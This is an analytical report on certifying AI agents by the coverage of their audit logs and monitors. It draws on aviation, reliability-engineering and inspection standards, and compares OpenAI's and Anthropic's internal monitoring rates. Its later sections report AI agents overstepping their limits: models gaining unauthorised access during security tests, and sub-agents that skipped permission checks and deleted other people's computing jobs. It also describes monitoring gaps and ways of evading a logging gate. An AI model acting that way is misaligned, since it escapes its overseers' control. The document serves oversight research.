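*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) defines these criteria for the previous edition, DO-178B, which graded them the same way. Suppose a program releases a payment if a manager has approved it or the amount is below a limit.

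Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement in the program at least once. Decision coverage also requires each condition as a whole to come out both true and false. Suppose a program must block any payment that is over a limit and has not been approved. Two large payments, one approved and one not, would achieve decision coverage, but a program that ignored the limit would pass both tests. Modified condition/decision coverage requires the tests to show that each part of the condition can change the result by itself, so the developer must add a small payment that nobody has approved.

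Testing every combination would be more thorough still, but a condition with 36 inputs has about 69 billion combinations, which would take about 22 years to test at 100 tests a second. Modified condition/decision coverage generally needs at least one more test than there are inputs, so the minimum here is 37.

DO-178C requires 100% of whichever coverage criterion applies, and the criterion becomes more demanding as the severity level rises, according to LDRA's *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis* (2025). A certifier of agents could do the same by requiring records of reads, partial monitoring of changes, and both monitoring and human review of every payment. DO-178C also requires more independence as severity rises. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, lists 71 objectives for Level A, 33 of them "with independence", and 62 for Level C, 8 of them with independence.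 The equivalent for agents would be to require an independent record for payments first.

DO-178C also requires the developer to find out why the tests left any code unexercised. LDRA's examples of resolving such a gap include removing dead code and identifying deliberately deactivated code. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that if more tests are necessary, the developer must write them from the software's requirements, not from the code, because a test written from the code treats the code's behaviour as correct. A certifier could likewise require an explanation for every missing payment record, and confirmation of the payment from the bank, even when the number of gaps is within the limit.

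The standard is weaker as evidence for any particular number. Holloway found that the official rationale gives almost no reason for the requirements at Levels B and C. The committee "deemed" statement coverage satisfactory for Level C and considered decision coverage sufficient for Level B. The Level A requirement was a compromise between exploring all of the program's logic and keeping the work manageable for developers, based on experience with three aircraft programmes. So even in aviation, the committee ordered the requirements by severity but set each one by judgement and practicality. Holloway considers the standard successful, but coverage is only a small part of it, so its record is weak evidence that these particular requirements are right.

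Aircraft developers can also keep adding tests until they reach 100% coverage, because they measure it on a fixed program before it flies. An operator of AI agents can't repeat a past payment to get a better record of it. A 100% requirement is therefore harder to meet for live actions than for code, and some allowance for explained gaps is reasonable.

### Thresholds for the invented deployment

The following thresholds are illustrative and are not recommended for real deployments. They all use audit-grade coverage, with fewer required fields for reads.

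| Stratum | Audit-grade coverage | Gaps allowed in 30 days | Automated monitoring | Human review | If the gate cannot save a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 99.9% | 2, each explained | 100%, before payment | 100%, before payment | Refuse the payment |
| Changes | 99.9% | 98 | 25%, afterwards | Changes the monitor flags | Proceed with a gap marker |
| Reads | 99% | 19,000 | 0.2%, afterwards | Reads the monitor flags | Proceed with a gap marker |

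A single wrong payment can be serious and hard to reverse, so partial monitoring is not enough. Reviewing all 2,000 payments takes about 17 hours a month, and refusing payments during a 43-minute outage delays about two of them. The two allowed gaps are for records that exist but are incomplete, for instance because another system has lost the approval. If the bank statement shows even one payment by the agent with no record, that payment must have bypassed the gate, and the firm should fail.

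The figures for changes depend on how many mistakes the firm can tolerate. If one change in 1,000 is wrong and records are missing at random, 98 missing records a month would leave about one wrong change a year unrecorded. If errors are ten times as common among the missing records, about one a month would go unrecorded. The 25% monitoring rate assumes that the firm can repair about ten wrong changes by hand. At Aegis's false-positive rate, the monitor would wrongly flag about 294 changes a month, which would take two and a half hours to review.

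The agent can keep making changes during an outage only if the firm can undo them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* suggests giving agents a "propose" version of each tool that takes actions, so that a separate system applies the change and keeps a history for reversing it. Even so, 43 minutes without full records would use up the month's allowance. Changes to suppliers' bank details belong in the same category as payments, because they determine where the money goes.

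Reads matter mainly as evidence about other actions and as a sign of mass copying. Monitoring 0.2% of them means examining 3,800 a month, which gives a 95% chance of noticing at least one improper read by the time 1,497 have occurred. That may be acceptable for old invoices but not for salaries or medical records, so sensitive files need their own stratum with a much higher monitoring rate. The lower coverage threshold also cuts the certifier's sample of reads to about a tenth of what a 99.9% threshold would require.

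Together these limits allow 19,100 gaps, so the firm could pass with overall coverage of about 99.0%. A single 99.9% threshold would not protect the payments, even though it would look much stricter. The firm now has 160,000 gaps, so it would fail under either rule.

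## What should happen to a certificate when coverage falls?

A certificate granted in March is worth little if logging breaks in April and the certifier does not respond. The certifier needs to set rules in advance for what happens when coverage falls. Software operations, factory inspection and US air-pollution law each have such rules.

### Error budgets

*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in Google's book on running reliable services, distinguishes three terms. A service-level indicator is a measured quantity, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service-level objective is a target for that quantity, such as 99.9% over 30 days. A service-level agreement is a contract with consequences for missing the objective. For an AI agent, coverage is the indicator and the threshold is the objective. The certificate is more like an agreement, because an operator can lose the certificate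 by missing the threshold.

The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective permits:

error budget = (1 − target) × number of policy-relevant actions in the period

A 99.9% objective gives the invented firm a budget of 2,000 missing records in 30 days. Its agent takes about 2,778 actions an hour, so a three-hour logging failure loses about 8,333 records, or 4.2 times the budget. Coverage for the period falls to 99.58% even if the log is complete for the other 717 hours.

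At Google, the budget settles a standing dispute between developers, who want to release new versions quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, developers may keep releasing as long as some of the quarter's budget remains. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) sets out the rules for a hypothetical mobile game. If errors over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except top-priority and security fixes. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must also hold a postmortem to investigate the causes. For the invented firm, about nine minutes without logging would be enough to require a postmortem.

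Thurgood estimates that changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, so halting changes helps. Agent logs could plausibly fail for similar reasons, for instance when a firm adds a connector and forgets to link it to the log. A certifier could therefore respond to a fall in coverage by freezing the agent's version and tools before taking anything away.

Thurgood's four-week window rolls forward, so it counts losses on either side of a month's end together. With calendar months, the firm could lose 2,000 records on 31 March and another 2,000 on 1 April and still meet both months' objectives. The drawback of a rolling window is that after a three-hour failure the firm stays over budget for 30 days, however quickly it repairs the fault, so it needs another way to show that it has recovered.

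### Fast and slow alerts

An operator should hear about a problem before the budget has gone. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* measures how fast a service is using its budget with the burn rate:

burn rate = share of records missing in a window ÷ share that the objective allows to be missing

share of budget spent = burn rate × length of window ÷ length of period

At a burn rate of 1, the firm uses its whole budget in exactly 30 days. Since 30 days contain 720 hours, one hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses 14.4 ÷ 720, or 2%, of the budget. Google suggests a 2% loss in one hour as a starting threshold for a page, an alert that calls an engineer immediately. Slower losses produce a ticket, which an engineer can handle on the next working day.

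| Window | Burn rate | Missing records at the invented firm | Budget spent | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 40 | 2% | Page |
| 6 hours | 6 | 100 | 5% | Page |
| 24 hours | 3 | 200 | 10% | Ticket |
| 3 days | 1 | 200 | 10% | Ticket |

If logging stops completely, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts 43 minutes. The one-hour alert fires after about 52 seconds, when 40 records are missing. If the log instead drops one record in 500, the burn rate is 2 and the budget runs out on day 15. Neither page ever fires, but the three-day alert produces a ticket after 36 hours. Google also recommends checking a second window, about a twelfth as long, so that an alert stops soon after the problem does.

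To get these figures, the firm would have to compare the agent's log with an independent record every few minutes. If it compared them only overnight, a three-hour failure could end before anyone received an alert.

Burn rates also work poorly for payments, because the firm makes fewer than three an hour. One missing record gives a burn rate of about 360 for that hour and uses half of the two-record budget. For low-traffic services with the same problem, Google suggests generating artificial requests, combining small services or lowering the target. Combining payments with reads would hide the payments again. Artificial payments would help, but Google warns that successful test requests can mask failures that affect only real ones. Where each request is valuable and nobody will retry it, Google accepts that a business may want to investigate every failure, although the alert then comes too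 late to prevent the loss. An alert about an unrecorded payment would also come too late, so the firm needs a gate that refuses any payment it cannot record.

### Unspent budget is not permission

Google treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum. A team that aims for 99.99% should exceed it only slightly, because further reliability would use time that could go into new features. Google planned outages for one internal service, Chubby, because it had become more reliable than its objective, which encourages users to depend on it too much. An operator who managed audit records this way might skip testing a new payment connector because the month's budget still allowed 1,500 missing records.

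This would be a mistake, because a missing record is unlike a failed request. When a request fails, the user usually sees an error and can try again. When a record is missing, the action has still happened, and it may have been the most harmful one that month. A person who wanted to hide 50 fraudulent payments would need only 2.5% of the firm's overall budget for missing records. Google recognises that failures differ in kind. In its example of an address-book application, engineers promptly fix a fault that stops profile pictures from loading, but taking the whole service down is appropriate if the application shows one user's private contacts to another.

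The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) states that an acceptable quality level gives the contractor no right to supply any defective unit. A certifier could adopt the same principle, so that the budget covers accidents but deliberately leaving an action unrecorded is a breach, however much of the budget remains.

The exemptions in Thurgood's policy need changing too. The policy lets a team keep working on new features if a company-wide network problem caused the outage. For a certificate, the cause should affect what the operator has to repair but not how many records count as missing, since the auditor lacks them either way. The policy also sends disputes about the calculation to the chief technology officer. In certification, that officer would work for one of the parties, so an outsider would have to decide.

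### A separate budget for each stratum

The obvious fix is to give each class of actions its own budget. Under the illustrative thresholds from the previous section, the firm may have two inadequate records for payments, 98 for changes and 19,000 for reads. The table compares these budgets with a single budget of 2,000, assuming that actions arrive steadily and continue during the failure.

| Logging failure | Payments (budget 2) | Changes (budget 98) | Reads (budget 19,000) | All actions (budget 2,000) |
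|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, for 3 hours | 8 | 408 | 7,917 | 8,333 |
| Payments only, for 3 hours | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Reads only, for 6 hours | 0 | 0 | 15,833 | 15,833 |

When only payment logging fails, the firm uses four times its payment budget but just 0.4% of the single budget. When only read logging fails, it uses nearly eight times the single budget but stays within its read budget. In both cases, the separate budgets give the more sensible result.

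But a firm can exceed a very small budget by chance. Suppose the firm's system leaves one payment record in 2,000 incomplete on average, for a long-run coverage of 99.95%. It would still leave more than two records incomplete in about 8% of months, and would have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Automatic suspension would therefore hit many firms whose long-run coverage is above the threshold. It would be better for exceeding the payment budget to trigger restrictions and an investigation.

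### Switching between levels of inspection

Factory inspectors allow for luck by looking at several lots together. Under the 1989 Department of Defense standard, which the international standard ISO 2859-1 closely resembles, a supplier moves between levels of inspection according to recent results.

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail |
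| Tightened | Normal | Five consecutive lots pass |
| Tightened | Discontinued | Five lots in total fail during tightened inspection |
| Discontinued | Tightened | The supplier takes corrective action |
| Normal | Reduced | Ten lots pass with few defects and production is steady |
| Reduced | Normal | One lot fails or production becomes irregular |

The department cancelled its standard in favour of non-government ones, as EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1), Military Standard* (1995) records, but the method is still in use. FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, written for food inspectors, gives the same conditions for moving between normal and tightened inspection under ISO's 1999 edition. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the ISO rules with a running score in place of the ten-lot condition for reduced inspection. The 2026 edition keeps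 these levels and adds skip-lot inspection, where inspectors leave out randomly chosen lots from suppliers with consistently good results. ISO says the purpose is to protect the buyer automatically when quality falls and to give the supplier an incentive to keep it high.

Under tightened inspection, a batch has to meet a stricter standard to pass. For a 99% threshold, the certifier might normally check 628 actions and allow two failures, but allow only one under tightened inspection. The chance of passing a deployment with 99% coverage would then fall from 5% to about 1.3%.

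The two-in-five rule greatly reduces the harm from repeated testing. In twelve monthly tests under the normal plan, a firm with 99.9% coverage has a 27% chance of failing at least once but only about a 2% chance of failing twice within five consecutive months. The Department of Defense also applied its switching rules separately to each class of defect, which for an agent would mean applying them separately to each stratum.

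These rules are slow, though, because a supplier has to fail at least seven lots before inspection stops, two under normal inspection and five under tightened. If each lot is a month of actions, the agent could keep its certificate for seven months while losing most of its records. Daily lots would shorten this to a week, but a day with no records would still count the same as a day just below the threshold. A certifier therefore needs a separate rule for sudden, severe failures. Reduced inspection also requires steady production, so a firm should return to normal inspection when it introduces a new version of the agent or its logging software.

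### Making missing data expensive

Part 75 of Title 40 of the US Code of Federal Regulations deals with a different kind of gap, missing data from power stations and other plants that measure their emissions continuously. The plant must fill each gap with a substitute value, which becomes less favourable to the plant as the monitor's record gets worse. Many of these plants need a tradable allowance for every ton they report, so an operator could save money if hours without a working monitor counted as zero emissions.

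Monitor data availability measures that record as the share of operating hours with valid data. eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* requires established plants to calculate it hourly over their previous 8,760 operating hours (a year of continuous running). eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets the substitutes for missing data. The table gives those for sulphur dioxide, with an invented plant in the last column.

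| Data availability | Short gap | Long gap | Reported value for a 30-hour gap (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (up to 24 hours) | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher | 140 |
| 90% to below 95% | Average of the hours before and after (up to 8 hours) | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher | 160 |
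| 80% to below 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | Same | 220 |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | Same | 900 |

Suppose the plant's readings were about 100 before and after the gap. With a good monitoring record, it reports 140 for each missing hour, and with a very bad one it reports 900. Each further hour of missing data lowers availability and raises the values reported for later gaps, so the operator has a reason to repair the monitor quickly. A plant that can show its pollution controls were working during the gap may use lower substitutes in the bottom two bands.

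A plant in the top band can be without data for 5% of the year, or 438 hours, and still report only the average of the neighbouring hours for each gap of up to a day. If emissions rose sharply while the monitor was off, the report would not show it.

A certifier could charge for unrecorded actions in the same way. Suppose the invented firm may make at most 200 changes a month that breach policy. It makes 98,000 changes, 500 of which have no record, and 98 of the recorded ones are breaches. The total then depends on the substitute:

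- At the average breach rate of the recorded changes, the gaps add less than one breach, for a total of about 98.
- At the rate on the worst day of the month, say 2%, they add 10, for a total of 108.
- If every unrecorded change counts as a breach, they add 500, for a total of 598.

The certifier could estimate breaches among the missing records from the average rate when coverage of changes is at least 99.9%, and from the worst day's rate when coverage is between 99% and 99.9%. Below 99%, it could count every missing record as a breach. At 99.5% coverage, the firm would pass with 108 breaches. With 1,000 missing records, its coverage would drop just below 99% and it would fail by a wide margin.

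Averaging has the same weakness here as at the power station, and it is more serious for an agent. Suppose the firm has records of all 98,000 changes and deletes the records of 90 breaches. Coverage stays above 99.9%, but the reported total drops from 98 breaches to 8. Under the full charge, which counts every missing record as a breach, deleting the record of a breach leaves the total unchanged, and deleting any other record raises it. The full charge should therefore apply to payments from the first missing record, and a payment with no record of approval should count as unapproved. Averages are suitable only where the operator has little to gain from hiding an action and the chance that a record is missing doesn't depend on what the action was.

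Emissions are also easier to estimate than actions. A plant's operator knows how many hours it ran and has a regulatory maximum for its emissions, and neighbouring hours help in estimating a missing one. A certifier needs an independent count to know how many actions are missing, and a missing change may be harmful even if the one before it was ordinary. Counting an unrecorded action as a breach penalises missing evidence, and the certifier should not report it as a finding that the agent broke the rules.

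### Checking coverage every day

All these designs require repeated checks, which are harmless if a program examines every action but increase the risk of error if the certifier relies on samples. Suppose the certifier tests a fresh sample each day for evidence that coverage has fallen below 99.9%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. As with repeated attempts at certification, the risk accumulates, so a firm exactly at the threshold has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

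Adding each day's sample to the earlier ones slows the rise in the risk of failing by chance but does not stop it. If the certifier applies a 5% test to the growing sample indefinitely, a firm exactly at the threshold will eventually fail. Dividing the 5% risk equally among a fixed number of tests does not help, because a certificate that stays in force has no fixed last test.

Confidence sequences solve this problem. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one moment chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each check, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The certifier can therefore review the results after every check and stop at any time, and the risk that any interval misses the true value stays at or below 5%.

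An imaginary bet shows how this works. Suppose the certifier wants to show that coverage is better than 99.9%. It starts with €1 and bets against the claim that coverage is 99.9% or lower. After each randomly chosen action, it multiplies its money by

- 0.9999 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.0009, if the action has a record
- 0.0001 ÷ 0.001, or 0.1, if it does not

If coverage is exactly 99.9%, the average multiplier is 0.999 × (0.9999 ÷ 0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1, so the certifier gains nothing on average. If coverage is lower, it loses money on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, a theorem in probability, the certifier's money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. If it does reach €20, the certifier can conclude that coverage is above 99.9%, with at most a 5% risk of error over the entire series. To build the confidence sequence, the certifier makes a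 similar bet against every possible coverage figure and discards each figure whose bet reaches €20.

| Missing records found | Checks needed in a one-time plan | Checks needed with continual looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,327 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5,885 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 8,443 |

A certifier that looks at the data continually needs more checks for the same result, but it does not have to choose a row in advance. A firm with 99.99% coverage would pass after about 4,470 checks on average.

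The certifier can detect a fall in coverage by betting in the opposite direction, but a long clean history slows detection. Suppose it starts with €1 and multiplies its money by 10 for each missing record and by about 0.991 for each present one. After 3,000 clean checks it has about two trillionths of a euro, and it would need 14 missing records in a row to reach €20. It should therefore start a new bet each month and whenever the agent's version changes. With twelve bets a year, raising the target from €20 to €240 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. The certifier also has to sample actions individually rather than by run.

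### From warning to recertification

Google Cloud describes a graded response to a missed objective. Automated alerts come first, then the reliability engineers ask the developers for help. The engineers block releases only if the 30-day budget runs out before anyone has found the cause. A certifier could respond in similar stages, as the following rules for the invented deployment illustrate. In these rules, "inadequate" means missing or incomplete.

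| Stage | Trigger for changes (rolling 30 days) | Trigger for payments (rolling 30 days) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 49 inadequate records | 1 incomplete record | The firm informs the certifier and looks for the cause |
| Restriction | 99 inadequate records | 3 incomplete records | The agent proposes actions and a person carries them out; the firm releases no new versions except repairs |
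| Suspension | A second restriction within five months, or no cause found in 14 days | Any payment with no record | The certificate stops covering that stratum |

Suppose the firm's log storage fails for three hours on day 10. The gate blocks about eight payments, which go through later. Reads continue, and the 7,917 that go unrecorded use 42% of the budget for reads. Changes also continue, each leaving only a marker that it ran without a full record. The first alert reaches the firm's engineers within two minutes. After 22 minutes, half the budget for changes is used up and the firm receives a warning.

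The restriction starts automatically after 44 minutes. For the rest of the failure the agent can only propose changes, so about 309 of them wait for a person. The firm ends up with 99 inadequate records instead of 408. An automatic restriction therefore penalises the failure and also limits the damage, which a monthly review could not do.

The firm finds a full disk, adds storage and sets an alarm for low space. Because the 99 gaps stay in the rolling window until day 40, the certifier lifts the restriction after five consecutive clean days instead of waiting for the percentage to recover. It then halves the firm's gap budget for the next 30 days, as a form of tightened inspection.

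The next morning's bank statement shows a payment the agent made during the failure, but the log has no entry for it. The gate should have refused that payment, so the agent must have reached the bank another way. That day, the certifier suspends the certificate for payments but leaves the certificate for reads in force. The firm finds an old payment connector that still has valid credentials. Since the agent could have used it before, the firm has to compare earlier bank statements with its log.

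For recertification, the certifier can borrow from *MIL-STD-1916*, one of the successors to the 1989 standard. It allows a supplier to return from tightened to normal inspection only after correcting the cause of the failures and passing five consecutive lots. After a complete stop, inspection restarts at the tightened stage. To be recertified, the firm first cancels the old credentials. The certifier then tries to send small test payments by every known route, including the old connector, and confirms that each one either fails or leaves a record.

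A trial period follows, because a suspended agent makes no payments and so produces no evidence that the repair worked. During the trial, the agent makes real payments below a low limit, a person approves each one, and a program checks them all against the bank statement every day. At the usual volume of about 467 payments a week, the trial has to last about six and a half weeks, because a one-time test needs 2,995 payments, all recorded, to show with 95% confidence that the repaired system records at least 99.9% of payments. If another payment goes unrecorded, the trial ends, and the firm must find the new cause before it can start again from zero.

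## How much of their agents' activity do AI developers cover now?

Few organisations publish real coverage figures. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the only developers known to have published information about their offline monitoring. In offline monitoring, a program examines agents' actions after they have taken them. The figures below all measure monitoring coverage of agents that work inside these two companies, not agents that customers run.

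### OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what its staff want. The monitor, then OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

The remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from bespoke or local setups. This gap is concerning because unusual setups may well lack other standard safeguards too. The restriction to coding is a larger exclusion, because the denominator omits internal agents that do other kinds of work.

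An outside estimate from the summer includes some of that other work. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks stress-testing the monitoring from inside OpenAI. They could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR estimated 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached OpenAI's models through its Responses API, an interface for other programs, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, counting only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. The testers also found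 weaknesses in the monitoring system itself. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

The unmonitored share of traffic is eight times as large at the July figure of 99.2% as at the March figure of 99.9%. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because they are four months apart and "coding-agent traffic" may include more or less than Codex. But a certifier that required 99.9% coverage would have passed OpenAI on the March figure and failed it on the July one.

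The API traffic could matter more, depending on its volume. If it made up a tenth of the two categories together, between 96.8% and 98.7% of the total would be eligible for monitoring. If it made up half, the range would be about 87% to 97%. Eligible exchanges still have to reach the monitor, so the share actually monitored may be lower. But Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that the findings describe the system up to 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so coverage may be higher now.

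### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's earlier *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, along with security monitoring and monitoring of proposed code changes. Its summary of findings lists internal monitoring among the safeguards against sabotage by AI models but does not give the share of activity covered. Anthropic said in its April risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview that it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring.

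Anthropic gave much more detail in its next risk report, published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July. Two commentaries give the same monitoring rates from it: *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a security blogger, and *Anthropic Risk Report*, a longer one by Zvi Mowshowitz. In the table, a prompt is what the model receives before a step, and a completion is what it produces at that step. With extended thinking, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

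| Internal traffic | What the monitor examines | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common harnesses | Completion only | All |
| Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Exchanges from the most common coding harnesses in which a tool call might have a real impact | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
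| Any traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also examines everything the first one flags. Both monitors cover "most" internal users. Anthropic leaves some non-coding use out of offline monitoring but logs most of that traffic. After filtering out common false alarms, its researchers read about 50 runs a week. If the invented firm read that many of its 20,000 monthly runs, its review coverage would be about 1%. Anthropic presumably has far more runs, so its share would be lower.

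Anthropic has in effect divided its traffic into strata and monitored the riskier ones more heavily. This is a sensible way to use limited monitoring capacity, but it depends on guessing correctly where the risk is. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, an agent would have to misbehave about 1,500 times for a 95% chance of detection.

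Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives a similar account of what the company had missed. Anthropic investigated only after a disclosure by OpenAI, and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but mostly it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

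Anthropic says it has since expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". This is probably a real improvement, but the statement is too vague to be much use to a certifier. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%, and it may refer to forms of use, amounts of traffic or something else. Covering a form of use also doesn't imply examining all of it, since traffic sampled at 0.2% is covered in a sense.

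Anthropic has a more ambitious goal for its records. In its safety policy, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the company plans for an "eyes on everything" state in which it logs all critical AI development activities and uses AI to analyse the logs. It intends to reach that state by the time its models can substantially automate AI research. This amounts to a target of recording 100% of critical activities, though the company decides which activities are critical. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is not close to that target yet.

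### Why the two companies' figures are not comparable

OpenAI's 99.9% and Anthropic's 25% are shares of different totals, and the two companies' monitors receive different material, so the figures don't show that OpenAI monitors four times as much.

Suppose an imaginary developer's agents handle 1,000,000 exchanges in a month. Half come from common coding harnesses and use extended thinking, and 200,000 of those include a tool call that might have a real impact. The other half come from agents that use tools for other work, without extended thinking. If the developer monitors at Anthropic's rates, ignoring flagged traffic and the inconsistent 0.02% sample, it can truthfully publish any of these figures:

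| Claim | Exchanges examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coding exchanges in which a monitor examined the completion | 500,000 of 500,000 | 100% |
| All exchanges in which a monitor examined the completion | 501,000 of 1,000,000 | 50.1% |
| All exchanges in which a monitor examined both prompt and completion | 51,000 of 1,000,000 | 5.1% |

A second developer, which gives its monitor the full context of 99.9% of coding exchanges and monitors nothing else, would score 99.9% on the first row and about 50% on each of the others. The first developer scores slightly higher on the first row but only a tenth as high on the last. The difference matters because a completion can look harmless without its prompt. For example, a command to delete a folder may be what the user asked for or something the user had just forbidden.

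Measured coverage also depends on the unit counted. Roughly half of the tokens from Anthropic's agent harnesses reach the prompt-and-completion monitor at some point, even though it samples only 25% of the relevant exchanges, probably because a prompt usually repeats the conversation so far. OpenAI's "traffic" could mean tokens, exchanges or whole runs, and a gap of 0.1% in one of these could be much larger in another.

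Readers also can't calculate an overall figure from Anthropic's rates without knowing how much traffic is in each row. In the example, moving 400,000 exchanges from the coding half to the other half would cut the middle figure from 50.1% to about 10% without changing any sampling rate.

Comparable figures would probably have to come from outside both companies. Jotautaitė's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test six claims about its monitoring, the first of which concerns coverage. Her organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot of this approach with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes oversight of agents' actions as one of three measurements for the public to follow, and the company plans to let embedded evaluators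 from several organisations monitor the measurements. The evaluators would still need to agree on a denominator for coverage, or their verified figures would not be comparable.

### The agent that deleted other people's jobs

Anthropic's August report also discloses failures, two of which are useful tests of a coverage condition. In one, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was neither logging this employee's AI use nor monitoring it offline. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks. The sub-agents were also unmonitored, and Anthropic discovered the agents only after one deleted a large number of computing tasks running on the cluster.

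An overall threshold would probably not have exposed this gap. Suppose one employee of the invented firm runs unlogged agents, which take 1,500 of the firm's 2,000,000 actions in a month. Recording coverage is then 99.925%, and the firm passes a 99.9% threshold.

A separate stratum for the most sensitive systems would work much better. If the agents take 10,000 actions on those systems, including all 1,500 unlogged ones, coverage of the stratum is 85%. The certifier can only find this figure by reconciling the agent log with the cluster's own records. It should also count every user's actions, because a rule that covers "most users" can leave out the user whose actions matter most.

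Even with perfect records, preventing the deletion of the jobs would have required a control that acts beforehand. Anthropic says it now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the permission checks. Its offline monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive clusters.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The other failure involved people chatting with models rather than agents taking actions, but it tests the same kind of rule. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block dangerous exchanges, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on traffic from the outside contractors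 who rate and improve the models' answers. During that period, about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags.

Whether an overall threshold would have caught the 133 million unmonitored exchanges depends almost entirely on which traffic counts toward the total. To stay within the 0.1% that a 99.9% threshold allows, they would have to be part of a total of at least 133 billion, or about 400 million a day. A large developer that counted all its customers' traffic could conceivably reach that. If it counted contractor traffic separately, coverage of that traffic would be zero. The contractors' traffic was labeled as internal use, so a rule that counted only external traffic would have excluded all 133 million exchanges, and coverage could have been 100%. A certifier therefore needs a rule that no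 setting that turns off oversight can also remove the affected traffic from the total.

The certifier would also have to compare the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the classifiers examined. The flag log could not distinguish a contractor platform where the classifiers weren't running from one where they ran and found nothing wrong, because neither would produce any flags. An operator who watched only for sudden drops in coverage would also have missed the problem, because coverage of this traffic had been zero since the safeguards were introduced.

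A certifier could have found the fault with little effort by planting tests, which means sending harmless messages through the contractors' platform that were designed to trigger the classifier. The first one to get an ordinary answer would have revealed the fault. Planted tests work only if someone has listed the platform as a route to test, and planted payments have the same weakness.

The gap also affected a published safety judgement. In February, while the classifiers were still off for contractors, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It has since raised that rating to "low". A certificate granted in February on the same evidence would have needed revising too.

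Anthropic had retained transcripts of the contractors' exchanges, so it could later use a newer model to search them for misuse. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic had no such record for the deleted jobs, so it cannot confirm its belief that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake.

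## If an action is covered, will a mistake in it be caught?

A mistake in a covered action often goes uncaught. Coverage measures how many actions a log, a monitor or a person reached. Before anyone can stop a harmful action, a monitor has to flag it, the filters that remove false alarms have to keep the flag, and a person has to recognise the problem in time to act.

Effective coverage is the share of harmful actions that make it through all these stages to someone who recognises them:

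effective coverage = P(recorded) × P(monitored | recorded) × P(flagged | monitored) × P(kept | flagged) × P(recognised | kept)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate applies only to harmful actions that got through the stages before it. The table shows what happens to 1,000 harmful actions in a hypothetical pipeline.

| Stage | Success rate | Harmful actions remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The log records the action | 99.9% | 999 |
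| A monitor examines it | 25% | 250 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 200 |
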